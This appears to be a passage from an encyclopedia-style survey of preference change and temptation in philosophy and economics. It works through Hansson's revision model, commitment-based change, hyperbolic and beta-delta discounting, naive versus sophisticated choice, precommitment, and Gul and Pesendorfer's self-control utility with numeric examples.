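Grüne-Yanoff's main example is a diner who prefers an Afghan restaurant to a Bangladeshi one and the Bangladeshi one to a Chinese one. After trying the food again, she prefers the Chinese restaurant to the Afghan one. She can't simply add this to her other preferences, because the three together would form a cycle. Bradley's equations don't help her because, if the restaurants are the cells, she has to decide on all three new desirabilities before she can use the equations.

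The philosopher Sven Ove Hansson developed a model of preference change based on logicians' work on how to revise beliefs. His model represents a person's preferences as a set of comparisons between pairs of options, and has four operations. In a *revision*, she adopts a new preference. In a *contraction*, she gives one up without replacing it. *Addition* brings in an option, as when a new restaurant opens, and *subtraction* removes one.

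Hansson's rule is that she should make the change she has to make, stay consistent, and otherwise keep her preferences as close as possible to what they were. Leaving ties aside, the diner has three ways to put the Chinese restaurant above the Afghan one:

| New ranking | Comparisons reversed |
|---|---|
| Chinese, Afghan, Bangladeshi | 2 |
| Bangladeshi, Chinese, Afghan | 2 |
| Chinese, Bangladeshi, Afghan | 3 |

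The rule excludes reversing the whole ranking. Hansson lets the modeller decide between the other two rankings by specifying which options the experience has "loosened". If the diner has reconsidered only the Chinese restaurant, she should still rank the Afghan one above the Bangladeshi one, so only the ranking in the first row remains.

Grüne-Yanoff gives three reasons for changing preferences as little as possible. Working out a new set of preferences and getting used to it takes effort. Old preferences preserve the results of past thinking, even when a person has forgotten her reasons for them. Stable preferences help her carry out long-term plans and remain recognisably herself. Strohmaier and Messerli note that these reasons make most sense if preferences are states of mind. If a preference were only a pattern in someone's choices, it would be hard to see why revising it would take any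 effort.

The rule is only a default, though. Suppose the Afghan and Bangladeshi restaurants both have a Pakistani chef and serve similar food. If the diner now prefers Chinese to one of them, she probably has reason to prefer it to the other, so reversing the ranking would be sensible. Grüne-Yanoff admits that Hansson's model doesn't easily accommodate such reasons.

It is also unclear how to measure the size of a change. Suppose there is a fourth restaurant, which the diner ranks last. She could move the Afghan restaurant down to third place or all the way to the bottom. Both changes are equally small if we count the restaurants she moves, since she moves only one. But if we count the pairs whose order she reverses, moving it to third place reverses two and moving it to the bottom reverses three. Grüne-Yanoff thinks that counting pairs is more natural, because the effort of revising comes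 from giving up particular comparisons.

Hansson's model assumes that the diner's preference has changed and works out what else should change with it. Strohmaier and Messerli proposed in 2024 that the same considerations can determine whether a preference changes at all. Two medical students, Doyle and Paris, have equally strong preferences for medicine over physics. After both see a patient die, Doyle switches to physics and Paris stays in medicine. They already knew that patients die, so neither has learned anything relevant.

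Strohmaier and Messerli explain the difference by how *committed* each student is to the preference. An experience suggests a new preference and has a certain intensity. The person first finds the new ranking that would break commitments with the smallest total size. She adopts it only if the experience's intensity exceeds that total. If the patient's death has an intensity of 7, it overcomes Doyle's commitment of 6 but not Paris's of 8.

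Commitment in this sense differs from strength of preference. A fickle lover wants one person intensely and someone else two days later. Most people only slightly prefer having $1,010 in the bank to $1,000, but it would take something like a religious conversion to reverse that preference.

The model also implies that a preference is harder to change when others depend on it. Suppose Doyle ranked biology between medicine and physics, with a commitment of 2 to medicine over biology and 3 to biology over physics. To put physics above medicine, he would also have to give up at least one of these preferences. The least total commitment he could give up would be 6 + 2 = 8, so the same experience would no longer be enough and he would stay in medicine.

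### Tastes that people form or choose

Economists have mostly been interested in how people's own behaviour changes their tastes. In Robert Pollak's 1970 model of habit formation, a consumer needs a certain amount of each good and gets utility only from what she has beyond that. The more of a good she consumed last year, the more of it she needs this year.

Suppose someone has $100 a year to divide between coffee and everything else. Each year she needs half as much coffee as she drank the year before, and she splits the rest of her money equally between the two. In the first year she has no habit, so she spends $50 on coffee. The next year she needs $25 worth and splits the remaining $75, so she spends $62.50 on coffee. The year after that she spends about $65.60, and her spending levels off at about $66.70. Her income and the price of coffee stay the same throughout.

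In this model, past consumption changes a person's needs according to a fixed rule. Two people who start with the same needs and have the same history of consumption therefore cannot develop different tastes. With these numbers, a temporary craze for coffee cannot have a permanent effect either, because spending returns to $66.70 from any starting point. Pollak's consumer doesn't foresee that drinking coffee now will make her need more later. Adding that foresight makes the model very similar to Becker and Murphy's.

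People may also have some control over what they come to like. In *A Theory of Chosen Preferences*, B. Douglas Bernheim and three co-authors (2021) suppose that a person adopts a worldview, which determines how she judges her experiences. When she considers a new worldview, she judges the future partly by her current worldview and partly by the new one. The weight she gives to the new one depends on a trait called *mindset flexibility*.

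For example, an ambitious office worker might have little chance of promotion. If she stays ambitious, she will rate her coming years at 2. If she learned to value free time instead, she would stop trying for promotion. She rates that life at 0 under her present worldview, but would rate it at 8 under the new one. With a flexibility of λ, she values the switch at (1 − λ) × 0 + λ × 8 = 8λ, so she will make it if λ is above a quarter. If her prospects improved and she rated an ambitious life at 6, she would switch only if λ were above three-quarters.

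Her basic preferences change here because her prospects change. Her flexibility stays fixed, as does how each life rates under each worldview. In the model, a person with no flexibility will never adopt a worldview that would lead her to live worse by her present standards. It is less plausible that people can pick their worldviews at will. The office worker probably can't stop wanting promotion just by deciding to, though she might manage it gradually by spending time with people who care about other things. A further question is whether she should judge her future by preferences she doesn't yet have. The same question comes up when people decide whether to have children.

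### What could refute these models?

Hansson and Grüne-Yanoff are giving advice about how to revise preferences, so a diner who reversed her whole ranking after one good Chinese meal would be ignoring their advice, not refuting Hansson's model. A critic of such a model should look for a case where the advice is bad, as it may be when two restaurants share a chef. Bradley also says that he wants to prescribe how people should think and decide, given their limitations, rather than describe how they do.

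Dietrich and List's model is mainly descriptive, although they add that one can use it to say which properties ought to motivate people. If the man with gallstones switched from the burger to the stale sandwich, a modeller could explain this apparent counterexample by saying that the sandwich is low in fat and that this property has started to motivate him too. Dietrich and List therefore require some further assumption about which properties can motivate a person, when they do so, or how he weighs them. Even a weak assumption can be enough to make the model testable. For example, if at most three properties can motivate him at a time, there are only eight possible bundles, so he cannot have a strict ranking of nine meals.

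Strohmaier and Messerli intend their model as both description and advice. To test it as a description, researchers would have to measure how intense an experience is without looking at whether it changed anyone's preferences. Strohmaier and Messerli suggest measuring how pleasant or unpleasant it was. It would count against the model if a mildly unpleasant experience changed a preference that a much worse one of the same kind had not changed, unless the person's commitments had changed in between. The model is harder to accept as advice. A bad case of food poisoning is a very intense experience, but someone who knows that it was a freak accident may think she has no good reason to stop liking oysters.

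The economic models are descriptive. Habit formation is the easiest of them to test, because economists can observe what people consumed in the past. Nobody can directly observe how flexible someone's mindset is, so if the office worker gives up her ambitions and a colleague with the same prospects does not, an economist can always say that the colleague is less flexible. That explanation is testable only if it also predicts something else about the colleague, for example that he will be slower to start enjoying life in a new city.

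## What should someone do who expects her preferences to reverse?

An office worker is about to take a coffee break and could spend it watching a television series. She would most like to watch one episode and then get back to work. Watching nothing would be dull, but she prefers that to watching two episodes and leaving her work undone. She knows that after one episode she will want to watch another. Afterwards she will wish she had stopped at one.

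Thoma (2017), in *Temptation and Preference-Based Instrumental Rationality*, uses this case to ask what such a person can rationally do. Her ranking changes and then changes back:

| | Best | Second | Worst |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the break | one episode | none | two |
| After the first episode | two | one episode | none |
| After the second episode | one episode | none | two |

Her decision tree has two branching points. At the first, she either puts on an episode or doesn't. If she doesn't, the tree ends. If she does, she reaches the second when the episode finishes, and either stops or keeps watching.

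A *naive* chooser plans without foreseeing the reversal. Of the three outcomes, she likes watching one episode best, so she puts one on, believing she will then stop. When it finishes she prefers to carry on, so she watches two, which she ranked last at the start and will soon rank last again.

A *sophisticated* chooser first considers the second branching point. She predicts that she would carry on, so putting on one episode would lead to two. Her real choice is between none and two, and she chooses none, drinking her coffee without the television. By the ranking she has before and after the temptation, she does better than the naive chooser. But she ends up with no episodes even though she prefers one to none at every moment, including when she is tempted.

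She could have her one episode if she kept to her plan despite her later preference. Philosophers call this *resolute choice*, and they disagree about whether it is rational. Naive and sophisticated choosers instead do whatever they prefer at each branching point, and differ only in what they expect.

### Which kinds of discounting cause reversals?

Thoma assumes that the worker's ranking will reverse. Economists usually derive such reversals from the way people discount the future, following Strotz's *Myopia and Inconsistency in Dynamic Utility Maximization* (1956). Strotz asked when a person's spending plans will be dynamically consistent.

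He distinguished two reasons for giving a future pleasure more or less weight. Someone may care especially about champagne on 26 September because it is her birthday, a reason that is as good in March as in August. She may also give the champagne less weight because it is a long way off, and this weight changes as the date approaches.

Let *D*(*n*) be the weight of a reward that is *n* days away. When she compares a reward on one day with a reward on the next, what matters is the ratio *D*(*n* + 1)/*D*(*n*). As the two days get closer, *n* falls. Her comparison is therefore safe from reversal only if the ratio is the same for every *n*. If we call this ratio δ (here a discount factor, not a rate of decay), then

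*D*(*n*) = δⁿ

This is *exponential discounting*, in which each further day of delay reduces the weight by the same proportion. Strotz proved that, when weights depend on delay, only exponential discounting guarantees that people will still want to follow their earlier plans. Those plans can still be imprudent, since someone with a very low δ may plan to spend all her money in a month and then do so.

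In *hyperbolic discounting*, the weight falls steeply over short delays and more gently over long ones. A common formula is *D*(*n*) = 1/(1 + *kn*), where a larger *k* means more impatience. Economists more often use a simpler approximation called *quasi-hyperbolic* or *beta-delta discounting*, which Edmund Phelps and Robert Pollak introduced in 1968 and David Laibson later applied to saving. It values a stream of utilities *u*₀, *u*₁, *u*₂ and so on, starting today, at

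*u*₀ + β(δ*u*₁ + δ²*u*₂ + …)

The factor δ represents ordinary discounting. If β is less than 1, the person is present-biased, because everything that isn't immediate loses a further fraction of its weight.

Suppose β is 0.6 and δ is 1, and she can have 10 units of utility today or 15 tomorrow. The 15 is worth 0.6 × 15 = 9 to her now, so she takes the 10. But the day before, when both rewards were still in the future, they were worth 6 and 9 to her, so she would have planned to wait. The table compares her with two other people who also give tomorrow a weight of 0.6.

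| Discounting | Weight two days ahead | Values on the day | Values the day before |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential (δ = 0.6) | 0.36 | 10 against 9 | 6 against 5.4 |
| Hyperbolic (*k* = 2/3) | 0.43 | 10 against 9 | 6 against 6.4 |
| Beta-delta (β = 0.6, δ = 1) | 0.6 | 10 against 9 | 6 against 9 |

All three take the 10 when the day comes, but only the exponential discounter had planned to. The hyperbolic discounter changes her mind half a day before the 10 is due. The beta-delta discounter does so only when the 10 is available immediately.

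Strotz thought most people start life with discount functions that overvalue the near future, and that parents and society train them to plan consistently. He saw signs of the original tendency in how people schedule sacrifices, such as resolving to save from next month or to give up smoking after the weekend. The US Army offered volunteers a furlough that began on the day they enlisted, which Strotz thought would attract men who wanted army life but not right away.

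Reversals can also recur. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* describes a person who always intends to save for retirement but, each time she could contribute, prefers to spend the money on one more small indulgence first. She may reach old age without having saved, even though she never abandoned her plan to do so.

### A game between time slices

Strotz wrote that "the individual over time is an infinity of individuals", and theorists applied game theory to this idea. In 1973 Bezalel Peleg and Menahem Yaari treated the person at each decision date as a separate player, which economists usually call a "self". They looked for a Nash equilibrium, a set of strategies in which no player can do better by changing only her own.

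When the last date is fixed, theorists solve the game backwards. Echenique and Tserenjigmid (2023), in *Revealed Preferences for Dynamically Inconsistent Models*, set out the standard version for a beta-delta consumer with a sum of money to spend over three periods. They first work out how she will divide whatever is left after the first period between the second and third. They then find the first-period spending that best satisfies her first-period preferences, given that later division.

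Each beta-delta time slice cares about all the later ones, and if δ is 1 she cares about them equally. The slices disagree only because each gives extra weight to her own moment.

Backward reasoning does not always produce an answer. Strotz's rule is to choose the best plan among those one will actually follow. Gul and Pesendorfer (2005), in *The Revealed Preference Theory of Changing Tastes*, build on an example of Peleg and Yaari's to show that this rule may not be well defined when there are infinitely many options.

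In this framework, a sophisticated person predicts the later players correctly, whereas a naive person believes they will share her current preferences. Laibson (2018) illustrates the difference with two smokers. The sophisticated one expects not to quit next week, though she wishes she would. The naive one has been sure for years that he will quit the following week.

### When foresight helps and when it hurts

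*Doing It Now or Later* (O'Donoghue and Rabin, 1999) shows that whether sophisticated people do better than naive ones depends on which comes first, the cost or the reward of an activity.

In their main example, a cinema shows a mediocre film this Saturday, a good one next week, a great one the week after, and the best in the fourth week. Seeing them is worth 3, 5, 8 and 13. On one of the four Saturdays, you have to write a report and miss that day's film. The reward for the report comes later and is the same whichever Saturday you choose, so only the missed film matters. Suppose β is 0.5 and δ is 1.

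If you are naive, you compare missing a film worth 3 today with missing one worth 5 next week. You count the later loss at half its value, 2.5, so you go to the cinema and plan to write the report next Saturday. That Saturday you compare 5 with half of 8 and put the report off again. In the third week you compare 8 with half of 13 and put it off once more. You write the report in the fourth week and miss the best film.

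If you are sophisticated, you foresee that you would put the report off in the third week. Waiting in the second week therefore means missing the best film, a loss that counts as 6.5. Writing the report that week means a loss of only 5, so you would write it then. Knowing this, you can safely see the mediocre film in the first week.

Now suppose there is no report and you have a coupon for just one of the four films. The pleasure comes immediately. If you are naive, you skip the first two films because you expect to see the best one, which counts as 6.5. In the third week you give in and see the great film, since 8 is more than 6.5. If you are sophisticated, you know you would give in that week. Waiting in the second week is therefore worth only half of 8, which is less than 5, so you would see the good film. That makes waiting in the first week worth only half of 5, so you use your coupon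 on the mediocre film.

| | No present bias | Naive | Sophisticated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film missed for the report | mediocre (3) | best (13) | good (5) |
| Film seen with the coupon | best (13) | great (8) | mediocre (3) |

In both cases the sophisticated person acts earlier than the naive one, and O'Donoghue and Rabin prove that in their model she never acts later. Waiting is less attractive to her because she doesn't trust herself to behave well in future. This helps with unpleasant tasks, which she might otherwise put off for too long, but it can make her take a treat too soon.

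She may even act earlier than someone with no present bias. In another of their examples, a student has to write a paper on Friday, Saturday or Sunday. Saturday would be best overall, but she knows that on Saturday she would put it off until Sunday and miss the football match she most wants to watch. So she writes a worse paper on Friday, and her promptness might look like perfect self-control.

O'Donoghue and Rabin compare how well people do by taking the "long-run perspective", which gives every week equal weight. This is questionable, because the person at each time has her own view of what is best. However, the coupon example doesn't depend on this perspective. Even in the first week, the sophisticated person values the great film at 4 and the mediocre one at 3, so she would swap outcomes with the naive person.

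In the long-run comparison, a sophisticated person always does at least as well as a naive one when costs are immediate. When rewards are immediate, either may do better. A sophisticated person may, for example, avoid a treat with a large delayed cost by settling early for something less tempting.

Most people probably fall between the two types. They know that they are present-biased but underestimate by how much, and a little awareness may not be enough to stop them from delaying. Suppose your β is 0.5 but you think it will be 0.7 in future. You will expect to write the report by the third week, because missing the best film would then count as 0.7 × 13 = 9.1, which is worse than missing one worth 8. You will therefore put the report off in the second week. In the third week your β will still be 0.5, so you will put it off again and miss the best film, just as a fully naive person would.

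### Precommitment and its price

A sophisticated chooser can sometimes do better by changing the decision tree, as Ulysses did when he had himself tied to the mast. Strotz began his article with the passage from the *Odyssey*, and in 1979 the philosopher Jon Elster based a general account of self-binding on it in *Ulysses and the Sirens*. For Elster, people bind themselves when they do something now to make it more likely that they will act in a certain way later. The act has to work through something in the outside world, such as Ulysses' ropes, so making up one's mind doesn't count.

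*Precommitment* can remove an option or attach a penalty to it. In *The Intimate Contest for Self-Command*, Schelling (1980) mentions the Christmas savings plans that American banks used to offer, which committed customers to a deposit every week until November. Strotz noted that such plans paid too little interest to make much sense as investments. He chose to receive his own salary over twelve months instead of nine, although he could have used the interest he gave up.

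In *Autonomy for Changing Selves*, Pettigrew (2021) uses a decision tree to work through the effect. His example has the same structure as the television case. He would like to spend five minutes on social media, but knows that once he logs on he will want to stay for thirty. He adds an earlier choice of whether to install an app that logs him off after five minutes. If he installs it, he can log on and get his favourite outcome, minus the cost of the app. If he doesn't, he will stay off social media altogether. Suppose five minutes are worth 10 to him and staying off is worth 6. The app is worth installing if it costs less than 4.

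Pettigrew calls this only a partial solution, because he still can't have the five minutes without giving something up. Thoma similarly argues that the worker who watches nothing is, in effect, giving up the first episode to keep herself from watching the second.

A present-biased person may also be reluctant to pay for commitment. In an example of Laibson's, an effort of *e* has an immediate cost of ½*e*² and a later benefit of *e*. Judged in advance, the best effort is 1, which brings a net gain of 0.5. But when the time comes, someone with a β of 0.6 will maximise 0.6*e* − ½*e*², so she will make an effort of only 0.6. By her earlier standards this is worth 0.42, so committing to full effort would gain her 0.08. If she has to pay for the commitment today, however, she discounts this future gain too and will pay no more than 0.6 × 0.08 = 0.048. A naive person will pay nothing, because he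 thinks he will make the full effort anyway.

Commitment also reduces people's flexibility. An app that stops the television after one episode will do so even on an afternoon when the worker's meetings have been cancelled and she could happily watch two. Strotz thought the puzzle was why people don't bind themselves more often. He answered that they are unsure what they will want and what opportunities they will have, so they are also willing to pay to keep their options open.

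Precommitment does not always favour the future, either. Someone who borrows money for a spree commits her later time slices to repaying it. Strotz trusted people to choose well when all the dates involved were some way off, such as when deciding how much to save each year starting a couple of years from now. He was less confident about choices that involve the present.

### What is being maximised?

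At every branching point, the naive and the sophisticated chooser both maximise utility. It doesn't follow that their behaviour as a whole maximises anything.

Suppose that only one episode is left. The sophisticated worker will watch it, because she can't go on to a second. So she watches one episode when she could watch none or one, but watches none when she could also watch two. No single ranking of the three outcomes fits both results, since the first requires ranking one above none and the second requires the reverse.

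The naive worker has a similar problem. She chooses nothing over a double episode that she can't interrupt, but if she can stop halfway, she ends up watching the whole thing. According to Hammond, who studied such choices in 1976, this is to be expected. Under certain assumptions, naive and sophisticated choices each correspond to a preference ranking if and only if the two coincide.

They can coincide even when a person's preferences reverse. Selden and Wei (2015), in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*, show this for a beta-delta consumer with logarithmic utility, which means that each one per cent increase in spending adds the same amount of utility. Say that β is 0.6 and δ is 1, and that she has $220 to spend over three years and earns no interest. In the first year she maximises

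ln *c*₁ + 0.6 ln *c*₂ + 0.6 ln *c*₃

where *c*₁, *c*₂ and *c*₃ are her spending in each year. Her best plan is to spend $100, $60 and $60. But in the second year she has $120 left and maximises ln *c*₂ + 0.6 ln *c*₃, so she spends $75 and leaves $45 for the third.

If she is sophisticated, she foresees this and still spends $100 in the first year. With logarithmic utility, the division she dislikes lowers the value of her savings by the same amount however much she saves, so it gives her no reason to save more or less. Both types therefore spend $100, $75 and $45. Someone whose preferences never changed would do the same if she maximised

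ln *c*₁ + 0.75 ln *c*₂ + 0.45 ln *c*₃

throughout. These weights are neither exponential nor beta-delta. They belong to particular years, so she does not go back to favouring the present when the second year arrives.

Selden and Wei found another case in which a single utility function describes everything she does. Suppose each extra dollar in the third year is always worth the same to her, and only the value of second-year spending changes between the first year and the second. Her first-year choice then depends only on how she values first-year spending compared with an extra third-year dollar, so she spends the same amount in the first year whether or not she foresees the change. The utility function combines her original taste for first-year spending with her later taste for second-year spending.

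Such cases are special. If we replace the logarithm with other standard functions in the beta-delta model, the naive and sophisticated plans generally differ and no single utility function fits either. Someone whose tastes change may be open to a money pump, like the stamp collector with cyclical preferences, but Selden and Wei show that she can't be exploited this way in a market if a single utility function fits her choices.

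### What choices can reveal

Someone who saw only that the consumer spent $100, $75 and $45 could not tell whether her preferences had reversed. Donaldson and Selden (1981) concluded in *A Note on the Recoverability and Uniqueness of Changing Tastes* that what people buy can neither confirm nor refute the general hypothesis that tastes change, unless we assume some restriction on the preferences people might have.

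We might learn more from her investments. Selden and Wei point out that we can distinguish a naive consumer from a consistent one if both have to save by buying one-year and two-year bonds. In their example, a naive consumer would buy $60 of each and later sell $15 of the two-year bonds, while a consistent one would buy $75 of one-year bonds and $45 of two-year bonds at the start and keep them.

Usually, though, nobody records the plans people abandon. Echenique and Tserenjigmid therefore ask what we can learn from completed choices alone if we see a person choose from several sets of options. They assume she has one fixed ranking at the first decision and another at the second.

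A customer can choose between two cafés, one serving cake and the other pie. On Monday the cake café also has salad, and she goes there and eats cake. On Tuesday only the pie café has salad, and she goes there and eats pie. She can't be sophisticated, because if she foresaw what she would eat, she must have preferred cake to pie on Monday and pie to cake on Tuesday. But she could be naive, and choose the café each day for a salad that she then doesn't order.

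Now suppose the extra item is doughnuts, and each day she goes to the café without them. On Monday she eats pie at one café although the other had cake, and on Tuesday she eats cake at the other although the first had pie. A naive customer would expect to be able to order the cake or the pie wherever she went, so her choices would contradict each other. A sophisticated customer might be avoiding the doughnuts. Echenique and Tserenjigmid turn this kind of reasoning into exact tests. If a person's first decision is different every time, the tests identify all the patterns of choice that fit each type.

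Gul and Pesendorfer use another kind of evidence, a person's ranking of the menus from which she will choose later. A customer who would rather face cake alone than cake and doughnuts seems to expect that she would eat the doughnuts. Strotz would say that her preferences will reverse, but she may instead have one unchanging ranking, on which eating doughnuts is better than sitting in front of them and resisting. Gul and Pesendorfer show that any finite set of choices that fits Strotz's theory also fits a theory with an unchanging ranking of this kind.

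## Can one fixed utility function describe temptation?

Someone who avoids a café because it sells doughnuts may simply dislike having to resist them. Economists represent this dislike by letting people rank the menus they will choose from later, as well as the options on each menu.

### Larger and smaller menus

In standard theory, a menu is exactly as good as the best option on it. A diner who always prefers soup to salad is no better or worse off when a soup bar adds salad.

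Kreps (1979), in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, studied people who like to keep their options open. They consider a menu at least as good as any smaller menu it contains, and they may consider two menus combined better than either one. Kreps showed that such people choose menus as if they were uncertain about their future tastes. Suppose soup is worth 6 to a diner if she feels like something warm and 2 if she doesn't, while salad is worth 2 if she feels like something warm and 6 if she doesn't. If she thinks the two moods are equally likely, a menu with only soup or only salad has an expected value of 4. A menu with both is worth 6, because she can choose once she knows her mood.

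Temptation can make people want a smaller menu. In *Temptation and Self-Control*, Gul and Pesendorfer (2001) describe a woman who prefers a vegetarian meal in the morning but knows that she will crave a hamburger at lunchtime. She may go to a vegetarian restaurant to keep hamburgers out of reach. Someone who valued only flexibility would never prefer a menu with fewer dishes.

### The cost of resisting

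Suppose one restaurant serves only salad, another only burgers and a third both. The woman ranks the salad restaurant above the mixed one because the burger would tempt her, and the mixed one above the burger restaurant because she expects to resist. If she expected to give in, she would rank the mixed restaurant level with the burger restaurant.

Gul and Pesendorfer's main axiom allows both patterns. *Set betweenness* requires that if she weakly prefers menu *A* to menu *B*, she ranks the combined menu, which has everything on either, no higher than *A* and no lower than *B*. A standard chooser satisfies this because she considers the combined menu as good as *A*. The diner who is unsure of her mood violates it because she ranks a menu with both soup and salad above a menu with only one of them.

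The axiom follows from two assumptions about temptation. An option that a person doesn't choose can never make her better off, and only the most tempting option on a menu affects her. Suppose that, given the combined menu, she would choose something from *A* and be most tempted by something from *B*. With *A* alone she could make the same choice and face no more temptation, so the combined menu is no better than *A*. With *B* alone she would face the same temptation with fewer options to choose from, so the combined menu is no worse than *B*.

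Gul and Pesendorfer added versions of the four usual axioms for menus. They proved that a person satisfies all of these axioms exactly when we can give each menu *A* the value

*U*(*A*) = max[*u*(*x*) + *v*(*x*)] − max *v*(*y*)

where *x* and *y* each range over all the options on *A*. The function *u* is her *commitment utility*. If a menu has only one option, the two *v* terms cancel and the menu is worth the *u* of that option. The function *v* is her *temptation utility*, which measures how strongly each option tempts her. From any menu she chooses the option with the highest *u* + *v*. Her cost of self-control is the difference between the *v* of the most tempting option and the *v* of the one she chooses.

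| | *u* | *v* | *u* + *v* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salad | 5 | 0 | 5 |
| Burger | 2 | 2 | 4 |

With these numbers, the salad restaurant is worth 5 and the burger restaurant is worth 4 − 2 = 2. At the mixed restaurant she eats the salad, because 5 is more than 4, but her self-control cost is 2, so the restaurant is worth 5 − 2 = 3.

If the burger's *v* rises to 4, its *u* + *v* is 6, so she eats the burger. The mixed restaurant is then worth 6 − 4 = 2, the same as the burger restaurant. Resisting would have reduced her utility by 4, leaving her with only 1.

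In the first case, she would give up to 2 units of utility to eat at the salad restaurant, although she would eat salad at either place. Strotz's sophisticated planner has no such motive, since he binds himself only to change what he will later do. The two theories predict the same behaviour when resisting temptation would reduce the woman's utility so much that she always chooses the most tempting option. In the morning, she then ranks restaurants by the commitment utility of what she will eat there.

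### What stays fixed

In the first case, the woman's preferences are the same at lunchtime as in the morning. One ranking covers every combination of a meal and the menu she chose it from. Salad from the salad menu is worth 5, salad from the mixed menu is worth 3, and a burger from either menu is worth 2. If she goes to the mixed restaurant, she plans to have the salad and still wants it when she sits down. She is dynamically consistent, and her struggle with temptation fits utility maximisation.

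Gul and Pesendorfer do this by describing the options more finely, but set betweenness keeps their theory testable. If the woman ranked the mixed restaurant above both of the others, or below both, that would count against the theory.

Only her choice of restaurant shows that she is tempted. At the table she maximises *u* + *v*, which is an ordinary utility function, so someone who saw only what she ate would think she slightly preferred salad.

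We can measure it with lotteries. Suppose she is indifferent between the mixed restaurant and committing herself to a lottery with a one-third chance of a salad and a two-thirds chance of a burger. If salad alone is worth 5 and a burger alone is worth 2, the mixed restaurant must be worth 3. If the restaurant then replaces its burger with pizza, she still eats the salad, and the value of the menu rises to 4, pizza must have a *v* one unit lower than the burger's. Gul and Pesendorfer prove that, apart from some special cases, her ranking of menus fixes *u* and *v* once we have chosen a zero for each and a common unit. It therefore makes sense to compare the strength of a temptation with the benefit of resisting it.

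A fixed ranking also makes it easier to say what is good for the woman. In Strotz's theory, taking burgers off the menu satisfies her morning preferences but frustrates her lunchtime ones. In Gul and Pesendorfer's theory, it makes her better off.

All this assumes that she correctly predicts how tempted she will be and that the burger does not already tempt her when she picks a restaurant. A naive person would see no reason to avoid the mixed restaurant. Someone who picks a restaurant while hungry may choose it for its burgers, and we could not then infer her commitment utility from her choice.

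### Planners, doers and dual selves

Other economists treat self-control as a conflict between two parts of a person. *An Economic Theory of Self-Control* (Shefrin and Thaler 1978; final version 1981) divides the person into a *planner* and a series of *doers*, one for each period. Each doer controls spending in its own period and cares only about that period. Left alone, the first doer would borrow against all the person's future income and spend everything. The planner cares about the satisfaction of all the doers. By contrast, the multi-self game that theorists built on Strotz's ideas has no planner, and each player has some concern for the later ones.

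The planner can restrain a doer either by imposing a rule, such as a ban on borrowing, or by making the doer feel guilty about spending. Guilt makes the doer stop sooner but enjoy each purchase less. The planner adds guilt until a little more would harm the present doer as much as it would benefit the later ones.

Shefrin and Thaler used personal rules to explain why many students did not take subsidised loans at 3% interest, although they could have made a guaranteed profit by putting the money in a savings account. A student whose rule is never to borrow loses that profit, but she doesn't have to trust herself with the money.

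They also saw that a preference reversal does not by itself give someone a reason to restrict her later choices. Suppose a man prefers fish to meat at three in the afternoon and meat to fish at dinner. If he shops at three, he has no reason to buy fish unless he thinks his afternoon preference is the right one. But a woman who orders too much whenever she smells a restaurant kitchen regards her hungry preference as a mistake, so it is sensible for her to phone in her order beforehand.

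*A Dual Self Model of Impulse Control* (Fudenberg and Levine, 2006) similarly divides a person into a patient long-run self and a series of short-run selves. Both enjoy the same things in the present, but the short-run selves ignore the future. In each period, the long-run self first decides how far to alter the short-run self's preferences, which lowers the utility of both, and then the short-run self acts. The long-run self can predict the response, so the game reduces to a single problem in which the person chooses the action with the highest total of present and future utility, minus the utility lost through self-control.

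The numbers in the restaurant example could describe such a person. Suppose a burger gives her 4 units of pleasure now but takes away 2 later, while a salad gives her nothing now and 5 later. The burger is worth 2 in total and the salad 5. If she loses half a unit through self-control for every unit of immediate pleasure she gives up, resisting the burger lowers the salad's value to 3, and she eats the salad. If she loses a full unit, the salad's value falls to 1, and she eats the burger. When the loss is proportional to the pleasure she gives up, the dual-self model satisfies Gul and Pesendorfer's axioms.

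Present bias and the dual-self model can still lead to different behaviour. In O'Donoghue and Rabin's example of the report, the sophisticated person sees the mediocre film on the first Saturday and writes the report on the second. Fudenberg and Levine's person, if she is free not to write the report, either writes it on the first Saturday, when she gives up least by doing so, or never writes it. When some readers called this unrealistic, Fudenberg and Levine replied that in real life what people give up by acting varies unpredictably, which gives them a reason to wait.

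### When self-control gets harder

Fudenberg and Levine wanted to explain an experiment that Baba Shiv and Alexander Fedorikhin published in 1999. Participants memorised a two-digit or seven-digit number, then chose between chocolate cake and fruit salad. With the real desserts in front of them, 41% of those with the short number chose cake, compared with 63% of those with the long one. When the desserts were only photographs, the figures were 42% and 45%.

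Fudenberg and Levine reasoned that if remembering digits makes it harder to resist cake, then resisting one temptation should also make it harder to resist another. They therefore preferred a cost of self-control that rises more and more steeply. This changes the theory considerably. Suppose broccoli, frozen yogurt and ice cream are worth 10, 8 and 2 to a diner overall, and give her 0, 1 and 3 units of immediate pleasure. Suppose also that the cost of self-control is the square of the immediate pleasure she forgoes.

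| | Broccoli | Yogurt | Ice cream |
|---|---|---|---|
| Menu without ice cream | 10 − 1 = 9 | 8 | – |
| Menu with ice cream | 10 − 9 = 1 | 8 − 4 = 4 | 2 |

She chooses broccoli from the first menu and yogurt from the second. No single ranking of the three foods fits both choices, although her ranking of food-and-menu combinations never changes. Gul and Pesendorfer's theory excludes this behaviour because their diner ranks foods by *u* + *v* whatever else is on the menu. *Uphill Self-Control* (Noor and Takeoka, 2009) develops a theory with rising self-control costs that keeps set betweenness but gives up Independence.

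### Uncertain temptation and guilt

Set betweenness also excludes some ordinary kinds of temptation. Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2009), in *Temptation-Driven Preferences*, give the example of a dieter who wants to eat broccoli but may crave something sweet or something salty. Suppose the broccoli is worth 3 to her and either snack is worth 0. She can't resist a snack she craves, but easily resists the other. If the two cravings are equally likely, her menus have these values:

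| Menu | Sweet craving | Salty craving | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Broccoli | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Broccoli and cake | 0 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Broccoli and crisps | 3 | 0 | 1.5 |
| All three | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The last menu combines the two above it and is worse than both, which violates set betweenness. Dekel and colleagues replaced the axiom with weaker ones. One of them requires every menu to contain some option that the person would like at least as much on its own as the whole menu. Their theory can also explain why people sometimes pay for more restraint than they turn out to need, or for too little.

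In their theory, the dieter is still sure that broccoli is best. *Temptation with Uncertain Normative Preferences* (Stovall 2013) lets people be unsure about what is best, too. A diner might then want both soup and salad on the menu, in case her needs change, but still want the burger left off.

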